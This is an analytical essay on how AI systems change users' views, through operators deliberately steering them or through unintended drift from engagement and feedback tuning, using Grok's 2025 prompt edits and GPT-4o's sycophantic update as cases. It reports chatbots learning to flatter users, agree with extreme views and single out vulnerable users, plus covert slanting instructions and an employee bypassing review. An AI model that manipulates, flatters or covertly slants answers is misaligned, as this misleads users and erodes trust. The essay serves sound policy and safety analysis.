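# Remedies for deliberate AI manipulation and for unintended preference drift

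## Two ways an AI system can change what people want

AI systems choose much of what people read and watch, and answer a growing share of their questions. This can change what users want or believe in two ways. In deliberate steering, someone who controls the system sets it up to move users towards a particular view or choice. In emergent drift, users change without anyone intending it, because a company optimizes the system for something else, such as approval or time spent, and changing users happens to help.

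Lawmakers, engineers and psychologists have proposed many remedies for unwanted influence, including bans on manipulation, new training objectives and lessons in spotting tricks. A remedy that works against deliberate manipulation may do little about unintended preference drift, and vice versa. Judging any remedy requires knowing how AI systems are built and where in them the influence arises.

### How companies build and tune these systems

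A recommender system is software that selects and orders the content each user sees, such as videos on YouTube or posts on Instagram. It gathers candidate items, predicts how the user will respond to each, and puts the most promising at the top. It then uses what the user does next as data for later predictions. In *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Meta describes the criterion for its feed as "what you’re most likely to be interested in or engage with".

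A system's objective is the quantity that a company tunes it to increase. People choose the objective and sometimes change it. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that YouTube switched around 2011–2012 from counting clicks to counting watch time and session length, and that platforms in general converged on behavioural signals such as dwell time, shares and comments. Such measured use is usually called engagement. In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published code for its feed. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, X had removed its hand-engineered ranking features and relied on a model that predicts engagement from each user's history to order the feed.

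A chatbot goes through more stages, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Developers start from a base model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the chatbot behaves. Staff run automated tests and try the model by hand. The company also runs an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's before deciding whether to launch.

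The operator (whoever controls training, instructions and deployment) can quickly change the chatbot after launch by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. OpenAI patched the flattering version with a prompt edit late on a Sunday night, while the full return to the older model took about another day.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe one such tuning exercise at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward signal alongside helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the heart rate by 9.7%, and a weight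 of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The tone of the replies became bubblier. The most heavily tuned version also began to say goodbye needlessly. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The behaviour is trivial and the experiment did not look at users' opinions, but it clearly shows that optimization can produce behaviour nobody chose.

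Influence can enter almost anywhere along these chains. A person can most obviously write in a view through the system prompt, the fine-tuning examples or any hand-written ranking rules. The objective, the reward signals and the choice between test versions can favour influence even if nobody writes one in, though an operator could also design a reward signal to favour one political side. A model can also pick up manipulative habits from the base model's training text, which contains many examples of human manipulation. That counts as drift under the definition above, because the developers were optimizing for text prediction.

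### One outcome, two causal chains

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. A company runs a news assistant that picks six stories for each user every morning and answers questions about them. Over six months the assistant's users grow more hostile to the charge.

In one version, the company's owner dislikes the charge and has an engineer add a few lines to the system prompt. They instruct the system to put stories about costs to drivers first, quote critics before supporters, and not mention these instructions. By the next morning, every user gets slanted responses. In 2025, someone at xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, in a broadly similar way. An investigator could find the text of such a change, who wrote it and when.

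In the other version, the owner has no opinion about the charge. The company tunes the assistant for return visits and thumbs-up ratings. Stories about furious drivers get more replies than stories about bus timetables, so the ranking model moves them up. Users who ask why the council is robbing motorists give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so training makes the assistant more likely to agree. The product team tests two versions of the assistant and ships the one that people come back to more often. Users who have become angry about the charge open the app more, so their behaviour makes up more of the next round of training data.

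Several links in this second chain have some evidence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small safety-tuned chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. When those users asked political questions, the chatbot inferred their opinions from the wording and, as training went on, came to agree strongly with even extreme views. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated recommender that maximized long-run engagement. Its users all started with similar tastes, and it moved them well away from those tastes toward others that made their choices easier to predict. Both teams built simulated users who could be exploited in this way, so the results show that drift can happen but give little evidence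 of how often it does. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized trial with real users, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour that the campaign prompted, and the platform became lastingly more engaging, which was not the aim. None of the three studies measured real people's views on a policy, which is the last link in the chain and the weakest.

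A user who gets three stories about angry drivers and an answer that leads with the cost can't tell whether someone designed the assistant's slant or the system learned it. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, makes this argument about X in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026). He says earlier versions of the code contained explicit preferences for Elon Musk's posts. Now, he argues, programmers no longer need to write in a slant, because one can arise if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is an expert's interpretation, not a measurement, and X does not seem to have published the weights that would help to check it.

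Unintended preference drift can look deliberate. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An outsider who read those conversations would probably suspect a plan to prey on dependent people.

Experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an operator can steer opinion without leaving many crude tricks in the transcript. The experiments, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people, tested two versions of a chatbot with a covert goal, such as turning participants against a policy. One version was also told to use manipulative techniques like appeals to fear or guilt; the other was not, and was told not to deceive. In the public-policy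 conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such a technique, against 8.8% of the second's. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy, though the explicit instructions did make some difference on finance and health questions. The experiment doesn't compare steering with drift, because both versions were steering people toward a goal that someone had picked.

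### Persuasion and welcome changes of taste

Much influence is unobjectionable. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals, offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves people able to weigh them. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the capacity to reason. Neither pathway matches this distinction exactly. Deliberate steering can be rational persuasion, as when a health service sets up a chatbot to argue openly for vaccination. Drift fits even less well, because the word "deliberately" seems to exclude it from manipulation unless one is prepared to say that the system itself deliberates.

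People also welcome some changes in themselves. A tutoring program is useful only if it changes its pupils, and someone may ask a music service to teach them to like jazz. One natural test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. Recommenders are poorly equipped to apply this test because, as *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues, behavioural signals correlate poorly with what people want to want. For example, a person may watch a video only because it was eye-catching, but the record of the view is the same as if they had preferred it.

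### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

"Manipulation" has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions along four axes and focuses particularly on systems that manipulate without their designers intending it.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its score in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes, with the system's decisions at one end and its score at the other. If a path from decision to score runs through some fact about the user, the system has an incentive to control that fact. In the drift version of the news assistant, the path runs from story selection to users' anger to return visits, which are the score. The steering version doesn't need such a path, because the prompt slants the news even if hostility to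 the charge drives visitors away. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because training may be too short, or the model too weak, for the system to learn it.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to the system itself when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. One test they discuss is whether the system had alternatives and whether the action it took was at least as good as any of them, given its own model of the world and its own goals. This is hard to check for most current systems because nobody can directly read their model of the world. The paper makes no claim about machine minds, and it holds that designers remain responsible for what they build.

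The operator's intent is a fact about a person or a company, and the evidence for it is in instructions, emails and budgets. The owner who rewrites the prompt has this intent even if the model only follows instructions. In the drift version the operator lacks it, whether or not anyone attributes a plan to the software. The case is harder to classify if the company's own surveys show hostility rising and it does nothing. Some philosophers hold that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about the means, and a company trying to increase return visits might meet that standard. Under the definitions used here, the case is still drift. It becomes steering if the owner keeps the current version because it hurts the charge, even though the code is the same.

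Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from persuasion, where the target generally knows about the attempt, and from coercion, where the target knows and does not agree to it. There is no settled view of how much a person must be unaware of for a system to count as covert. Many users know that an algorithm picks their news but don't know what it optimizes. Both versions of the assistant are covert in that sense, and in the drift version the company may not know either.

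The remaining axis is harm. The 2023 paper reviews one proposal, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying that definition requires knowing what would have happened otherwise.

### Changed compared with what?

Hostility to the charge can rise because beliefs change or because preferences do. A belief is what someone takes to be true, for instance that the charge will cost a commuter £2,000 a year. A preference is how someone ranks outcomes, such as cheap driving against clean air. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model the two separately. At each step *t* there is a state of the world *x*, a preference state *θ* and a belief state *b*, and the next values follow a probability distribution

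P(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ),

where *a* is the system's action and *m* is the way designers have arranged the interaction. The separation matters in practice because one can check a belief about the £2,000 against the published tariff. No document can show that a person now cares too much about cheap driving.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that a system influences a person if the likely path of that person's preferences, beliefs and moods differs from the path they would have taken had the system done nothing. This definition leaves open whether the influence was bad. In the paper's example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy material, but after the change he would always want to see it and would approve of having changed. The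 mathematics can't determine which of Bob's preferences should count, and in a more flattering story with the same structure, the influence can seem desirable. Asking users afterwards whether they endorse a change may therefore show only that the influence worked.

The choice of comparison can determine whether the assistant appears to have raised or lowered opposition to the charge. Suppose 40% of its users opposed the charge in January and 55% in June, a rise of 15 points. There was a public debate in those months, and opposition might have reached 52% among users who got the same stories in order of publication, which leaves 3 points for the ranking. If the users had replaced the app with a local paper that campaigns against the charge, opposition might have reached 60%. Compared with that, the assistant would have lowered opposition by 5 points.

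The 2022 simulation had the same difficulty. The recommender that optimized for long-run engagement scored 7.49 when judged by users' preferences at each moment, against 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next response. When judged by users' initial preferences, it scored −0.08 against 1.99. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change, but even then users' tastes moved, towards the opposite side from where the engagement-driven systems pushed them. There is no obvious reason to treat that movement as neutral. If people left to themselves would have become more polarized, a system that matched the natural path would polarize them too.

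A critic can object to deliberate steering because of how it treats people, as well as for its effects. Covertly instructing an assistant to turn readers against a charge wrongs those readers, whether or not polls later shift. Unintended drift involves no such instructions. A critic can still object to a particular reply if it uses fear or flattery. But if the assistant only picked true stories that people were keen to read, the complaint has to rest on what happened to the users, and someone has to choose the baseline for measuring that change.

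## Why a remedy for one can miss the other

Suppose a new law forbids companies from covertly instructing AI systems to turn users against a policy. The owner who dislikes the driving charge would have to delete those instructions from the system prompt. The company that tunes its assistant for return visits gave no such instructions, so it wouldn't have to change anything, and its users could keep getting angrier. Engineers might instead find a way to stop users' anger from raising the assistant's score. That would help at the second company, but the first owner's instructions would still be in the prompt.

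The general argument goes like this:

1. A remedy works only by acting on something that is present in the chain of causes behind the influence.
2. Tools aimed at intent, such as bans on purposeful manipulation, act on a person's choice to influence users. Emergent drift contains no such choice.
3. Some tools act on what optimization rewards or selects. They include redesigned objectives, myopia (training a system to count only immediate results) and exposure diversity (showing users a wider range of views than the system would otherwise pick). Someone who is steering the system can set or override all of these.
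4. So each family of tools leaves one pathway open.

Discussions of AI manipulation often focus mainly on either deliberate manipulation or unintended influence. The manipulation section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, deals mainly with people who misuse AI to manipulate others, though it notes that AI-generated content may also have unintended manipulative effects.

### Three possible answers

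The numbers in the following example are invented. They illustrate the logic and are not evidence about any real chatbot.

A user asks a chatbot about the driving charge. The system has three candidate answers and picks the one with the highest score, where

score = engagement + λ × slant.

Engagement measures how much the answer makes users reply and come back. Slant is 1 if the answer pushes the operator's view and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight the operator gives to slant. The balanced answer sets out costs and benefits, the flattering one praises whatever the user already thinks, and the slanted one argues against the charge.

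| Answer | Engagement | Slant | Score at λ = 4 | λ = 0 | λ = 4, flattery cut by 3 | λ = 0, flattery cut by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 0 | 5 | **5** | 5 | **5** |
| Flattering | 7 | 0 | 7 | **7** | 4 | 4 |
| Slanted | 4 | 1 | **8** | 4 | **8** | 4 |

With λ = 4, the slanted answer wins with 8 points. If the operator obeys a ban on steering and sets λ to 0, the flattering answer wins with 7. If engineers take 3 points off flattery but λ stays at 4, the slanted answer still wins. The balanced answer wins only with both changes.

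The two fixes also interact. At least in this example, removing the drift makes steering easier. Before anyone penalizes flattery, the slanted answer has to beat a score of 7, which takes a λ above 3. Afterwards it only has to beat the balanced answer's 5, so any λ above 1 is enough. An operator with λ = 2 would therefore serve the flattering answer before the redesign and the slanted answer after it.

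### Recommenders built to move users

Some researchers have deliberately added a term like λ to recommender systems, mostly for purposes that sound benign. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) describes the task of finding an "influence path", a sequence of items that leads from a user's present interests to an item chosen in advance, without exhausting the user's patience. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) ranks items by both how much each would raise the user's interest in the target and how likely the user is to interact with it. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to plan the path, for instance from comedy to science fiction.

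Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, want less popular items to get more exposure. Simply inserting such items puts users off, they argue, so their system gradually changes what users like. At each step it earns

*r* = *r*ᵃ + λ*r*ᵍ,

where *r*ᵃ reflects clicks or ratings and *r*ᵍ is the distance by which the user's estimated preference has moved towards the target. This is the same form as the score in the three-answer example. In one simulated test the system earned a cumulative reward of 29.99 per session, against 17.40 for the best rival method, and results got worse when λ rose above 0.1. Some of that advantage may come from the set-up, because simulated users quit whenever the system showed them three popular items in a row.

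Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, tried something similar with politics. Each simulated user had a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the system chose articles from seven categories between far left and far right. Sparr trained three versions that differed only in which clicks earned a reward:

- One version earned a point for any click. Users clicked on 60% of its recommendations and bunched around −0.5 and 0.25.
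- A polarizing version earned points only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles. It moved users to around −0.8 and 0.8, with a click rate of 59%. It tended to show mildly partisan users articles they agreed with and to switch to extreme ones once they were engaged. About half of the centrist users left.
- A depolarizing version earned points only for clicks on the three middle categories. Most users ended up around −0.25 and 0.25, and the click rate fell to 51%.

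Sparr wrote the rules of opinion change into the simulator, including one by which very distant views push people away, so the figures can't be applied to real platforms. But the experiment does show that the same software can produce both drift and steering. The version that rewarded any click shifted users' opinions although nobody had chosen where they should end up, and editing the reward was enough to turn that drift into steering. The depolarizing version is also steering, since someone did choose where users should end up. A platform that adopted it to reduce polarization would be replacing drift with steering, which many people might welcome.

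### Choices inside drift

Preferences can drift without anyone choosing to influence them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a platform that earns more from a click the closer the item is to the user's current opinion. Each click pulls the user's opinion part of the way towards the item. The platform's reward includes no target opinion, and an investigator looking for someone who chose the direction of change would find nobody.

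Real companies, however, make many choices that lead to drift, from which engagement measure they use to which version they ship. In their 2023 paper on definitions of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues warn that the outer loop of retraining and tuning might favour long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each model optimizes only short-term measures. Drift involves no decision to move users in a particular direction, but an intent-based rule misses it only if the rule requires such a decision.

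An owner can also exploit an engagement optimizer on purpose. Suppose the slanted answer in the example scored 8 for engagement instead of 4. It would then win even with λ = 0, so an owner who wanted the slant could get it just by choosing engagement as the objective. A ban on steering formally covers this, but an investigator could not prove from the code that the owner intended the slant. Changing the objective, a remedy meant for drift, would remove the slant unless the owner found another way to restore it.

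The classification is sometimes unclear even when the motive is known. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (2018) models a recommender whose reward favours profitable websites, and the recommendations shift users' interests towards the topics those sites cover. The operator has picked the sites but may be indifferent to the topics. The same line of code causes both effects, but it seems right to say that the operator steers users to the sites and that users' interests drift.

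Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) raised a similar problem about AI policy more generally in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to sorting all risks into intentional misuse and accidental failure, because some, such as AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. A company that sees hostility rising in its own surveys and does nothing is just as hard to classify.

Negligence law can cover some conduct of this kind, because liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, not on whether it wanted the harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury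 awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July. The case was about compulsive use and its effects on mental health, so it gives only indirect guidance on changed opinions.

A rule that depended only on what a company actually knew might backfire, since it would give companies a reason not to measure drift.

Some legal tools consider effect as well as intent. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, for instance, refers to a system's objective or its effect. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They also report that most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, yet courts still treat proof of it as key evidence. A ban that doesn't require intent can therefore cover drift, but the case may still be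 weaker without proof that anyone intended it.

### What a steerer can override

The claim that a steerer can get around a redesigned objective is most convincing when the steerer runs the whole system. If a regulator fixed the entire scoring formula, instead of only penalizing flattery, that would set λ to 0, but the owner could still write the slant into the system prompt, which takes effect after training. The owner could do the same under path-specific objectives, a training method meant to give a system no credit for results it gets by changing the user.

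Myopia can fail to prevent steering if the steerer rewards the system for each step. An influence path takes many steps, so a system that counts only immediate results should have no reason to follow one if the reward comes only at the end. But the guidance term that Xia and colleagues use rewards the system at every step for any movement towards the target, so the system doesn't need to look ahead.

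These tools also miss some drift. In its first statement on the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The flattering answer in the example also earns its 7 points immediately, so it would still rank first under a shorter horizon. Manipulative habits learned from training text are a separate problem, because they can appear without any engagement objective.

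Exposure diversity can constrain an owner who has to show users several views, provided that someone else decides which views count.

Someone who tries to steer users without controlling the system has less power. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) simulates outsiders, called propagators, who try to draw a platform's users towards a preset opinion. The recommender connects people whose opinions are similar enough and treats the propagators as ordinary users. In a test with eight users and two propagators, a reinforcement-learning program chose which opinions the propagators should express at each of 20 steps, and the users converged on the target. The simulation is tiny, and its users simply average the opinions they see.

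Propagators can deliberately influence others through a recommender without the operator taking any part. Holding the operator accountable, for example by banning operators from steering users, would not address this influence. Redesigning the recommender's similarity rule might limit it, because that rule determines whom the propagators reach and they can't edit it.

### How much of the argument survives

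The first premise, that a remedy has to act on something in the causal chain, is close to a truism, but it doesn't imply that the remedy has to act where the influence began. Both versions of the news assistant show the user a reply or a list of stories, and a check on those outputs could catch slant whatever its origin. OpenAI's emergency prompt edit also acted downstream of the training that had made GPT-4o flatter people, and the prompt is also what an owner would edit to steer deliberately.

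Some remedies address both deliberate manipulation and unintended drift, and either kind of remedy can cover a case that mixes the two. The strong version of the argument, that every remedy addresses one and misses the other, is therefore false.

A remedy that addresses only the cause of one problem, whether deliberate manipulation or unintended drift, gives no assurance about the other. A ban that applies only when an operator chose the influence won't cover drift that nobody has noticed. A better objective won't restrain an owner who can still change the reward or the prompt. How well a remedy works on the problem it does address depends on details such as the wording of a rule, the evidence an investigator can get and who can undo a technical change.

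## Two cases from 2025: Grok's prompt edits and GPT-4o's flattery

Two failures from 2025 resemble the two versions of the news assistant. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone edited the system prompt of the chatbot Grok to make it give particular answers about politics. At OpenAI, a training update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users, in violation of OpenAI's published rules. Both companies explained what had gone wrong and listed their repairs, so one can ask whether xAI's repairs would have prevented OpenAI's failure, and vice versa.

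### Grok in February and May

Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on X. In February 2025, some users asked it who spread the most misinformation there. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's displayed reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI already let users read Grok's prompt, and Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that this openness worked.

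Removing the line may not have brought back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The outlet suspects other controls, such as further fine-tuning, but offers no direct evidence, and a routine model update might have had the same effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

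At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to people who had asked about a baseball player's salary or the changing name of HBO's streaming service. xAI explained the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to:

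- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change
- add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review
- set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The edit may have had an effect its author didn't want. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general, and that Grok applied this instruction to a subject the author hadn't thought of. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI blamed the same unauthorized change for this answer.

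### Who changed the prompt, and why

CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reports that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" for the May edit without identifying anyone. The company also didn't explain how that person got past the review. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the prompts xAI then put on GitHub contained mostly technical instructions and no sign of political content. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the wording of the edit. Grok's replies to users described instructions to accept the genocide story as real, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent such descriptions.

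Musk had shared a post about murdered white farmers the day before the edit, and Grok corrected the post when users asked about it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspects Musk but concedes that it has no proof and that staff might have tried to tilt the chatbot in his favour. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* also mentions a disgruntled employee or a bad experiment as possibilities.

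The remedy depends on who was behind the edit. If an employee acted alone, tighter access to the prompt would probably have prevented it. If the owner wanted the edit, review by the owner's staff is a weak safeguard.

### What the published prompts revealed in July

In June, after a user complained that Grok was too progressive about political violence, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to the public prompt for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

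Outsiders quickly noticed the new lines in Grok's prompt, which The Verge reported on 7 July. The next morning, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who traced a rightward shift in Grok's answers to the changed prompt.

That same day Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, about seven hours after Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared. Publishing the prompt on GitHub had given some warning of a political slant, but it didn't prevent these posts. Readers could object to the new lines but couldn't remove them.

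xAI also said that the posts were caused by different lines from the ones people were reading. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a change to other code unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and that they stayed there for 16 hours. After running experiments, xAI blamed three of these instructions. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and "keep it engaging". In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

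In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, software developer Simon Willison looked for the line about offending people in the history of xAI's published prompts and didn't find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison argued that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Until it does, readers have to trust the company to publish the prompt it actually runs.

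The archive was more useful afterwards, when it let reporters compare Grok's answers under different prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July the changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the shift, and reporters could hardly have gathered it if xAI had kept the prompts secret.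 But exposure didn't deter the company from restoring, on 15 July, an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

Another problem in July didn't come from any known instruction. When users asked Grok 4, a new model, for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as a product of xAI it should look up what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), said that the underlying model also needed a fix. If xAI's explanation is right, users were getting answers slanted towards the owner's views although nobody had asked for that, and they could not have found the cause by reading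 the prompt.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The version of 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It says the assistant should not change its stance just to agree with the user, and should criticize people's work constructively instead of doling out praise. The spec also rules out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, and replying that she surely will counts as a violation.

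The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

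Automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test also went well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

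The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too inclined to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because some expert testers disliked it. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company patched the system prompt on Sunday night and began returning to the older version on Monday 28 April.

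OpenAI then promised to change how it approves models. Problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. The company would test for sycophancy before deployment, give hands-on testers' judgement more weight, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It would also announce updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

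### Whether the flattery came back

The rollback reduced the flattery but didn't end it. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The withdrawn version, HH, was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these crises, and case reports can't establish how much flattery contributed to them.

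GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy test score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Because OpenAI trained the model on this kind of score, its tests may exaggerate the improvement, but a drop of that size is probably real.

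The commercial pressure continued. After users complained that the new model was cold, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". The company said in its announcement, quoted in a user's post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such pressure might bring the flattery back, though none of this shows that it did.

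Sycophancy remained common across the industry. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarizes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, which compared how 11 chatbots from several companies and people responded to the same requests for advice. The people approved of what the user had done in 39% of cases. Lee reports that the chatbots' average approval rate was 49 percentage points higher, while English-language reports say the chatbots approved 49% more often. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. The study doesn't show whether ChatGPT improved after April 2025, because it didn't compare the chatbots with their own earlier versions.

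The same study has some of the best evidence that flattery changes users. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or reconcile. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, which would help a flattering version in an A/B test. Nobody seems to have measured how HH or the edited versions of Grok affected their users' beliefs.

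### Swapping the remedies

Two incidents can illustrate the argument about mismatched remedies but can't prove it. They are also unusual, because the replies were so absurd that users noticed within hours or days. An edit that reordered Grok's sources, or an update that made ChatGPT slightly more agreeable, might have gone unnoticed for months.

A ban on purposeful manipulation would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to make users angrier or more impulsive, and the *Model Spec* is evidence that the company wanted the opposite. OpenAI chose HH partly because people liked it and came back, but wanting a popular product is different from wanting to change what people believe.

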